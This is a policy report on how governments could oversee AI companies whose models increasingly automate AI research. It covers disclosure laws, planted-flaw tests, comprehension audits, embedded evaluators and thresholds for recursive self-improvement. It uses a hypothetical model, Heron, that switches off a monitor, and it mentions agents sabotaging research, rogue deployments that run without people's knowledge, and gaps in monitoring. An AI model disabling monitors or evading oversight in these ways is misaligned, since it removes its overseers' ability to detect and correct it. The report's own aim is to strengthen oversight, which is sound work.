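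The company would have to register before it developed or operated Heron in New York, but the registration wouldn't reveal what its internal models could do. The state would receive the same kind of quarterly summary as California. If the disabled monitor met a similar test of seriousness, the company would have to report it by March 13.

Illinois would require the company to have a safety framework and report qualifying incidents. The first independent audit would not take place until 2028, at least six months after the successor's release.

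**European Union.** On the narrow reading, the company would not have to submit a Model Report on Heron. It would submit one for the successor on July 1. That report would describe any use of the *successor* to develop other models and the plans for developing the successor further, but neither requirement directly covers what Heron did. On the broad reading, the company would have to submit a Model Report on Heron on January 1, when the Dublin staff began using a system built on it. The AI Office would then know that Heron was helping to develop another model before Heron had written much of the code.

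As far as the provisions discussed here show, none of these reports would have to include Heron's automation level. This fits the broader assessment by Chan and colleagues that mandatory reporting either covers internal AI research inadequately or doesn't specify which indicators companies should report.

| Law | Does it reach models used only internally? | Does it mention automated AI research? | What the company reports, and to whom | Deadlines and maximum penalty |
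|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" is undefined | No | A public framework; confidential risk summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if the model has a link to New York; "extensively" is undefined | Not in its internal-use provisions | A public framework; registration, confidential risk summaries and incident reports to the state | Registration before development or use; summaries every quarter; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger; $1 million for a first violation |
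| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably, given its similarity to the other two | Probably not | A safety framework, incident reports and independent audits | Annual audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | Yes, in the Code | A safety framework, Model Reports and serious incident reports to the AI Office | Model Report when the model goes on the market; 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

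## What a regulator would need to see inside a company

Heron's developer could obey every disclosure law now in force without telling anyone how much of its research Heron directs or whether anybody checks the results. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 list what governments should ask for. In September, Chan and colleagues proposed that companies report to governments and outside auditors on how likely an intelligence explosion is, whether one has begun, and how well people still oversee AI research. Reports on the first two would mostly use measurements of automation, spending and pace. Reports on oversight would cover how companies decide to expand their internal use of research agents, where agents take part in major decisions, who oversees them and what has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues think these duties are most warranted for companies whose models are the best at AI research or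 have reached some meaningful level of ability at it.

In November, Pistillo and colleagues proposed specific measures of oversight and asked for a CAISSI task force to turn them into a reporting standard. The measures focus on review and decision-making because agents already do most of the other work. The table lists the information requested in the two papers and ways to check a company's answers.

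| Question | Records to request | How to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what research is done? | Automation levels for each line of research; AI's part in major decisions | Trace recent experiments back to whoever proposed them |
| Who checks AI-produced work? | How much of it monitors cover and people read; defects that got past review | Plant flaws and count those nobody catches; question the staff responsible |
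| Which decisions do people keep? | A list of decisions that agents may not make | Plant bad proposals and count the approvals |
| What computing power and permissions do agents have? | What agents may use or do without approval | Compare the rules with access settings and logs |
| How fast does the company fix problems? | Times of the action, the flag, the review and the fix | Recalculate the delays from raw logs |
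| What incidents have occurred? | A record of each one, including failed attempts | Compare the records with monitoring data and staff accounts |

### Who decides what research is done

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report automation levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. But the company would decide where one line of research ends and the next begins. If Heron ran a whole post-training project, its developer could avoid flagging the project by grouping it with a neighbouring one that people direct closely. To check, an inspector could pick twenty recent experiments and trace each one through messages and agent logs to the person or AI that first suggested it.

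A person can also make a decision that AI has largely shaped. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to the approval process for major decisions, such as starting a training run. Staff would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Suppose Heron drafts three plans for the next training run and the research director picks one. Without the survey, the approval form would record a human decision and omit that every option came from Heron. Because staff may understate AI's part, an inspector should compare some answers with the drafts.

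### Who checks AI-produced work

AI monitors do most of the checking. At Anthropic, they flag about 100,000 of an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and safety staff read about 50, or at most one in a million of the total. OpenAI's disclosures imply a higher share for its internal coding agents, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

The Anthropic estimate assumes that the flags and the 50 readings come from the same monitoring process in a typical week. It covers only the company's most-used internal platform and counts only safety review, so it leaves out engineers who read an agent's code before merging it. People at Anthropic may therefore read more of what agents produce than the estimate counts.

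rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a second stage that filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers, so the 50 transcripts are not a random sample either. Only about one flag in 2,000 therefore reaches a person. This could be adequate if the filter reliably keeps the serious cases, but Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps.

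Hiring more readers would help only up to a point. At ten minutes per transcript, Anthropic would need about 420 full-time readers to cover every flagged transcript and more than 200,000 to cover all 50 million. A rich company could afford to have people read every flagged transcript, but it would still depend on AI to decide which ones to flag.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a test of the whole process. A tester plants known flaws, such as a faulty code change, among agents' ordinary work and counts how many get past both the monitors and the people. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples,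 or face sanctions.

Suppose a tester plants 200 flaws at Heron's developer. The monitors catch 170, and people catch 6 of the remaining 30. Together they miss 12 percent of the flaws, but people caught only a fifth of those the monitors missed. A regulator should ask for both figures, because human reviewers may be the only check left if the monitors fail. Apollo has run tests like this on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published a similar test of its human reviewers.

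A company could get a good score by planting obvious flaws, warning its staff or testing only where its monitoring is strong. If it catches 90 percent of flaws in monitored work but none in the tenth of its agents' work that is unmonitored, it misses 19 percent of flaws overall, not 10. The regulator, or a tester it trusts, should therefore choose the flaws and where to plant them. The result will probably still be too favourable, since people and AI monitors behave differently when they suspect a test.

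Real mistakes can supplement the planted ones. Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling agents' finished work and recording what review each piece received, what defects emerged later, and when. This takes longer, and two companies may disagree about what counts as a defect in a complicated analysis, but it can reveal kinds of error that no tester thought to plant.

### Whether staff understand what they approve

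*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something like a thesis defence for the people responsible for AI-produced research. Auditors follow a company's work and choose a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to the way the company trains its models. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to study for it.

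In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. No one has to know everything, as long as someone can answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when they approved it.

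The depth of understanding required depends on the subject:

- **Deep understanding:** the design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its research decisions.
- **Familiarity:** the main findings and the analysis of the results.
- **Limited understanding:** the inner workings of the model and the root causes of its behaviour, where staff need to know only what is generally known in the field.

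The audit has to allow for limited understanding to be feasible, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network works. But this allowance also means that Heron's developers could explain their training code perfectly, pass the audit, and still not know whether the successor has hidden goals.

Each audit would end in a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release, even an internal one, that depends on the contribution until the auditors verified the fix. Repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, would suspend the unit's authority to release systems and force the company to withdraw affected releases. A team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. They would also apply if the team didn't hold the meeting in time. Bodkin and colleagues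 don't want individuals to be disciplined for a failed audit, partly because fear would encourage cheating.

The audits are better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single dangerous gap. If a company's staff would fail on 25 percent of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. At 1 percent, it would need 230 audits for a 90 percent chance. Auditors can improve the odds by targeting risky work, but they could easily miss the one contribution that Heron had sabotaged.

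Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with data from more than 2,000 open-source code repositories, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the later period. Human review comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46 percent for other changes. Among accounts that submit large numbers of changes automatically, the share of changes that another person had formally reviewed fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent.

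The evidence is weaker for ordinary accounts. About 80 percent of their changes without detected AI use still received a human review, the same as before. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. The total number of comments may hardly have fallen either. If a team writes 2.83 times as much code and receives 40 percent as many comments per line, its total comments rise by about 13 percent. That would suggest reviewers are stretched across more code rather than giving up. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, and frontier companies may work differently from open-source projects.

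Staff at those companies report similar problems. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a programming library understood it less well.

No frontier company has tried comprehension audits, and the grading rules are untested. A company might assign one articulate person to learn each project well enough to pass, although auditors could insist on questioning anyone who played a material part in it. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found no problems, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was ineffective.

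### Which decisions people keep

A company can't show that people control the important decisions until it says which decisions those are. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the list might include starting expensive training runs, releasing models internally or externally, reducing oversight of agents, and pausing or retiring a model. They report that Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as automation increases but hasn't said which ones.

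A vague list of decisions reserved for people would be easy to satisfy. A company could include "large training runs" without defining "large", then let AI agents approve ten medium-sized ones. The list needs to specify amounts of computing power and the names or positions of the people who decide.

Planting flawed proposals would test whether the approvers use their own judgment. But an approver who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so the test also has to count how many sound proposals each approver rejects. The company should separately report every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for the approvers.

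### What agents can use

An agent's automation level doesn't show how much it could do with its autonomy. One AL5 agent might make code run faster on AI chips, while another designs and tests new kinds of model. Only the second could shape how a successor is trained and evaluated. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report how much computing power agents can assign to experiments without asking for approval, and whether the agents can use training runs and sets of evaluations.

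The limit on how many chips agents can use without approval has to cover the combined use of agents that can coordinate. If 30,000 agents could each use two chips, together they could use 60,000, which is within the range of a frontier training run. A report that gave only the limit per agent would make the amount look trivial.

Chan and colleagues propose permission lists, but a list can look strict while teams grant exceptions to it. An inspector would therefore also need to see the exceptions, the actual access settings and a sample of logs. Even basic figures on computing power can be hard to verify. METR planned to check how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, the check was dropped partway through the assessment.

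### How fast the company fixes problems

Pistillo and colleagues divide response time into the delays before a monitor flags a problem, a person reviews it and the company fixes it. In one incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. If OpenAI had reported only the detection time, its response would have seemed much faster than it was.

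Averages can mislead too. If a company fixes 99 problems in ten minutes each and the hundredth in 30 days, the median is ten minutes and the mean is about seven hours. Neither shows that one agent could misbehave for a month. Companies should report their slowest cases, along with the number of flags that AI resolved without human review.

A surge of flags could overwhelm reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people can process about 50 cases a week:

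5,000 / 50 = 100 weeks

This assumes that a person has to read every case, the company can't review any faster and no new cases arrive. The first assumption matters most. Anthropic's monitors produce 100,000 flags in an ordinary week, and automated filtering reduces them to about 50. If the filter handled 5,000 extra flags at its usual pass rate, people would have to read only two or three of them. The backlog would last 100 weeks only if all 5,000 passed the filter, which might happen in a serious incident in which the flags were correct.

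In an emergency, a company could move more staff to reviewing cases. Even with 20 times the usual capacity, clearing the backlog would take five weeks, which is very slow compared with agents that act in minutes. A regulator should ask for the most cases the company could review in a day, and should run a drill to check. A growing backlog during a real incident could also be a warning sign that the government might have to intervene.

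### What incidents have occurred

Chan and colleagues propose that the company record each attempt by an AI system to undermine research, including what the system did, when, on which task and with how much autonomy. The company would also record how it found out, how serious the attempt was and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. They would include failed attempts, because a rise in these would show a need for more oversight even if the monitors stopped every one.

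A company could keep its reported count low by defining "attempt" narrowly or by not looking hard, so the count is more useful alongside the results of the planted-flaw tests. If a company finds 12 incidents in a year when it catches 60 percent of planted flaws, the true number might be about 20. If it finds 18 the next year but catches 90 percent of planted flaws, the true number might still be about 20, even though the reported count rose by half. These estimates assume that real incidents are as easy to catch as planted flaws, but an agent trying to hide would probably be harder to catch.

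A register should include the company's own mistakes as well as misbehaviour by AI. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks for that model, but said the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another failure of safeguards. A register limited to agents that undermined research could omit both failures.

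### What the public could see

The companies currently decide most of what outsiders learn. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic for revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet, but only on the presumption that it isn't leaving out the worst.

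Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) cites text that would help people misuse AI and text that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. The company's August 2026 report added a reason specific to AI. According to rud.is, Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn about them.

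A company could use the same reasons to hide embarrassing facts, so someone outside the company should see what it removes. For the pilot report, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists other evidence that Anthropic shared privately, including results of its monitoring for faster AI research and the questions in a staff survey. The monitoring results might help a competitor, but the survey questions seem less likely to.

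An outsider can also warn the public about a serious risk without revealing company secrets or instructions for exploiting it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used non-public information from four companies to conclude that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. They recommend this for AI's part in major decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and its share of research spending. But there are so few frontier companies that a total may not protect them. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

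A reasonable division would publish results and rules, and reserve for government the details that would help an attacker, a competitor or a misaligned model:

| Subject | Publish | Give only to government and approved auditors | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Automation levels for broad kinds of task | Which projects AI leads, and the decision memos | Research plans are commercially valuable |
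| Review | Share of planted flaws missed, and share of work people read | The flaws used and where they got through | Attackers or models could exploit the gaps |
| Understanding | Number of comprehension audits and their grades | Full audit reports | The reports describe unreleased research |
| Reserved decisions | The complete list, and the share of bad proposals rejected | The planted proposals | Staff could prepare for the test |
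| Computing power and permissions | General rules and who can grant exceptions | Exact limits and access settings | The details affect security and reveal strategy |
| Response times | Typical and slowest times | Logs and emergency staffing | An attacker could time an incident to overwhelm reviewers |
| Incidents | Number, severity and a short account | Technical details of weaknesses | Others could repeat the attack |

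Some of the confidential material could become public later. Once a company has fixed a weakness, it usually has less reason to hide it, though similar weaknesses may remain elsewhere. A regulator could set an expiry date for each redaction and make the company justify any extension. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's August report still contains a redacted incident, and that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of such reports but has not done so.

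## Independent evaluators working inside companies

To judge whether a company has hidden too much, a person must see the full text and often the records behind it. An outsider can receive a report, visit for an audit or work inside the company. METR has done all three with Anthropic.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticised its arguments and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A reviewer of this kind can find weak reasoning but depends on the company to mention problems. For a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to query the model, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Since October, METR staff have also worked in Anthropic's offices.

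Suppose Heron switches off a monitor on March 10 and an engineer restores it that afternoon. The company's quarterly report might not mention this. An auditor who came in June might find it in the logs, but only if they sampled that day's entries. An evaluator working inside the company could ask the engineer about it the same week and see whether anyone then restricted Heron's permissions.

### Four levels of assurance

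*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. The AALs are unrelated to the automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and access | What it can establish | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems and anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
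| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, interviews across departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and practice that departs from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
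| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on what the company tells it. It could measure how often Heron files false reports, but might never learn about Heron's four months of internal use. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. Computing records and interviews would probably reveal Heron's work on its successor, if the auditor looked at that project. At AAL-3, the auditor would review the decision to let Heron write training code while the company was making it. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, the auditor assumes that the company may cheat, for instance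 by running a second Heron without safeguards on undeclared chips.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the model or its safeguards change materially, which could happen very often at a company that retrains its internal models every day.

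Working inside a company doesn't by itself move an evaluator up this scale. If the company can withhold documents, an evaluator who works there may establish less than a visitor with the authority to examine anything.

### What companies have agreed to

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. The last task is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement (RSI), because a model that helps train its successor could introduce a flaw long before the successor is finished and can be tested. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles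 for legislation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the METR team had started work. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, but that Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

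Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The choice of Accenture tests this principle, because much of Accenture's business is helping other organisations use AI, and Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

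Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give evaluators less access than employees have. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

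OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs. This is reasonable for answering a question chosen in advance, but it makes unexpected problems harder for an evaluator to follow from one team to another.

Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot early in the year, but they, like Nvidia and xAI, are bound only by the White House Accord's promise to use outside auditors or evaluators. That promise is weaker because a company could keep it with one auditor visit a year.

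### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research is the best available test of deep access, though it began a month before Amodei's commitment. According to Brinsa, METR could see unreleased models' benchmark scores, and Anthropic's researchers explained what the internal figures meant. METR also read the private version of the August risk report. It received more access than it had expected.

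METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Someone who watched only product launches would date a model's influence on research months too late, or miss it if the model was never released.

However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's own scores for them. METR had also planned to check how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped partway through. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues already include records of how a company allocates computing power. By their criteria, the assessment seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because it lasted long enough for AAL-2 and drew on interviews, but METR couldn't rerun the company's tests on the models that mattered most.

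METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the best evidence for them. It kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on that material. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

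Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

This problem is probably worse for RSI than for other risks. A company can often show that its model won't help build a weapon without revealing how it trained the model. But the best evidence that AI is speeding up research may be the discovery that a competitor would most like to copy. Even if the public never sees the unredacted version, a regulator or a second evaluator could read it and confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion.

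### Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, and American bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. Nuclear power is an even closer precedent, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Its long-standing rules require plants to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees.

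| | Nuclear inspectors | Bank supervisors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Access by law; the commission can order a shutdown | Can examine all of a bank's affairs and question officers under oath; their agencies can issue binding orders | None; access depends on Anthropic's agreement |
| Who pays | Mostly plant operators, through compulsory fees | At national banks, the banks, through compulsory fees | METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models |
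| Rotation | Normally no more than seven years at one site | Lead examiners typically move after about five years; senior examiners generally wait a year before joining a bank they supervised | No legal requirement |
| Reporting | To the commission, which publishes most inspection reports | To the agency, which keeps examination reports confidential | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact; no legal duty to tell the government |

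The companies pay for most of the oversight in both industries, but they can't choose their inspectors or withhold the money after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors at AAL-3 and above. A regulator would achieve much the same thing by charging every frontier company a compulsory fee and using it to pay the evaluators.

Both precedents also show the limits of access. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel before workers discovered the cavity in 2002. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout but failed to recognise the danger. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had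 recognised many problems but didn't act forcefully enough. An AI evaluator could fail in either way, and METR could not order Anthropic to fix a problem even if it found one.

### Goodwill, capture and staffing

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. An evaluator that fears losing access might soften its findings, and METR had acknowledged a similar pressure over redactions in the spring pilot.

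METR's right to publish makes expelling it more embarrassing for Anthropic, but only a legal right of access would prevent Anthropic from expelling it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until the law grants such a right, auditors should do as financial auditors do and draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. For example, if a company wouldn't show its computing records, the evaluator would treat its claims about safety spending as unproven.

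Gyges's more serious objection is that METR isn't independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Working in the same office as a company's employees every day could strengthen the social ties.

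These ties don't show that METR has distorted a finding. It publicly said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that the company said they hadn't, which suggests that it doesn't simply protect Anthropic. But oversight shouldn't depend on one organisation's integrity. Regulators could require evaluator rotation, waiting periods before people move between evaluators and the companies they assess, and more than one evaluator at each company.

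Some rules from financial auditing would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. Auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An evaluator that worked only for the six signatories of the Accord, and charged them all the same, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they evaluate. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, thinks publishing evidence is more useful at present than verifying companies' claims, because most of those claims are too vague to verify. The proposal works least well when companies insist on redactions, as Anthropic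 did.

There are also too few evaluators. Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees. Sending six to each of the Accord's six signatories would take 36, leaving nobody to write the tests or run the organisation. Money is a smaller problem. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest comes to $400 million a year, which would pay for 80 engagements at $5 million each. But many people who understand frontier training hold shares in the companies, so a complete ban on conflicts of interest could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. This would ease the shortage, but more of the people working on audits would have friends and former colleagues at the companies.

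### Trade secrets, model weights and government misuse

Every evaluator with access to a company's secrets is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, other attackers tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both as near misses.

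Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the work on their own premises and computers, as Anthropic does, and by limiting the most sensitive records to a few evaluators. Evaluators can answer many questions without the weights, as METR's assessment shows. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried hardware that lets each side hide its material from the other during a test, but so far only on small systems that weren't in production.

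Even an honest evaluator could leak information between companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who had seen a successful training method at one company might find it hard to forget while working at the other. Separate teams for each company would help, but they would require more staff, who are scarce.

Companies might worry more about the government than about theft. Officials with continuous access could pass a company's secrets to a favoured rival, punish a critic, or take a model for military or surveillance work that its developer had refused. Private evaluators provide some protection because they can give the government their conclusions while most of the evidence stays inside the company. But Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 will probably need government involvement, partly for enforcement and access to national security information.

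A law could limit how officials use the information, require a log of everything they open, and require court approval before they copy a model. It is already a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. These safeguards would not reliably restrain a government whose leaders wanted to misuse the access and controlled the people who enforce the law. The danger is much greater if officials can copy model weights than if they receive a list of incidents, so it is a better reason to limit what the government holds than to keep evaluators out.

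### Whistleblowers

Embedded evaluators still have to know where to look. An employee may be able to tell them, but the public won't necessarily find out. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning about a model, and nothing in writing confirmed it, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

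The engineer therefore needs a protected way to reach a regulator. The California and New York laws on frontier AI leave gaps in this protection, whereas federal law has protected whistleblowers in nuclear power and banking for decades. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Sen. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025, would bar AI companies from retaliating against workers who report dangers or violations.

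Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for disclosing undeclared computing power or theft. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At the same rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. That might not persuade an engineer whose shares are worth several million, and protecting those shares from retaliation could matter more than the reward.

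Evaluators and whistleblowers can also help each other. An employee could tell an evaluator which log to open, and the evaluator could then confirm the story from the log without naming the employee. Under Apollo's terms, this would count as an independent finding, so the evaluator would no longer need OpenAI's attestation.

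## Where to set a threshold for recursive self-improvement

Evaluators and whistleblowers can tell a regulator what is happening inside a company, but someone has to decide beforehand which facts call for action. A threshold attaches a duty to a stated condition, such as a training run above a certain size. Inspectors have to be able to measure that condition, and it has to arise while there is still time to act. A company shouldn't be able to avoid it by rearranging its work, and meeting it should mean that the danger has grown. No candidate threshold does well on all four tests.

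| Threshold | Can inspectors measure it? | Does it trip in time? | Is it hard to game? | Does it track the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easily | Yes, if the figure is low enough | Fairly hard, but better algorithms erode it | Poorly |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, on an agreed text | Yes, before post-training starts | No, because post-training can replace pretraining | Partly |
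| Ability at AI research | Yes, but long tasks are expensive to build | Yes, with a safety margin | Only if outsiders run the tests | Fairly well |
| Share of work automated | Roughly | Late, if companies report one overall figure | No, because companies choose the categories | Well for single lines of research, poorly for a whole company |
| Speed of progress | Roughly, after several models | Late | Fairly hard | Well for an intelligence explosion |
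| Loss of human approval | Easily | Very late | No, because someone can always sign | Poorly |
| Loss of human understanding | Yes, with planted flaws and audits | Probably | Only if outsiders choose the flaws | Well for loss of control |

### Training compute

Legislators like compute thresholds because a company knows the figure before training begins. California's SB 53 and both congressional testing bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which seemed likely to cover whatever the largest companies built. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less. If Anthropic's figure includes post-training, neither the law nor the bills would treat those models as frontier models. Yet Claude took over a growing share of Anthropic's research work that same year.

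Anthropic's plan for legislation sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, which would cover more of these models for a while. As algorithms improve, developers would need fewer operations to train such models, so more of them would gradually fall below this threshold too.

Training compute also leaves out the computing power a company uses to run its models. Heron's developer could double its automated research staff by running twice as many copies of Heron, without training anything new. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies have to report, but it is little help in judging when their research has become dangerous.

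### How perplexity works

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of what pretraining produces instead of what goes into it. A base model predicts text by giving each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how uncertain it was, on average, about the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the next four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its perplexity is

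(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(−1/4) = 0.01^(−1/4) ≈ 3.16.

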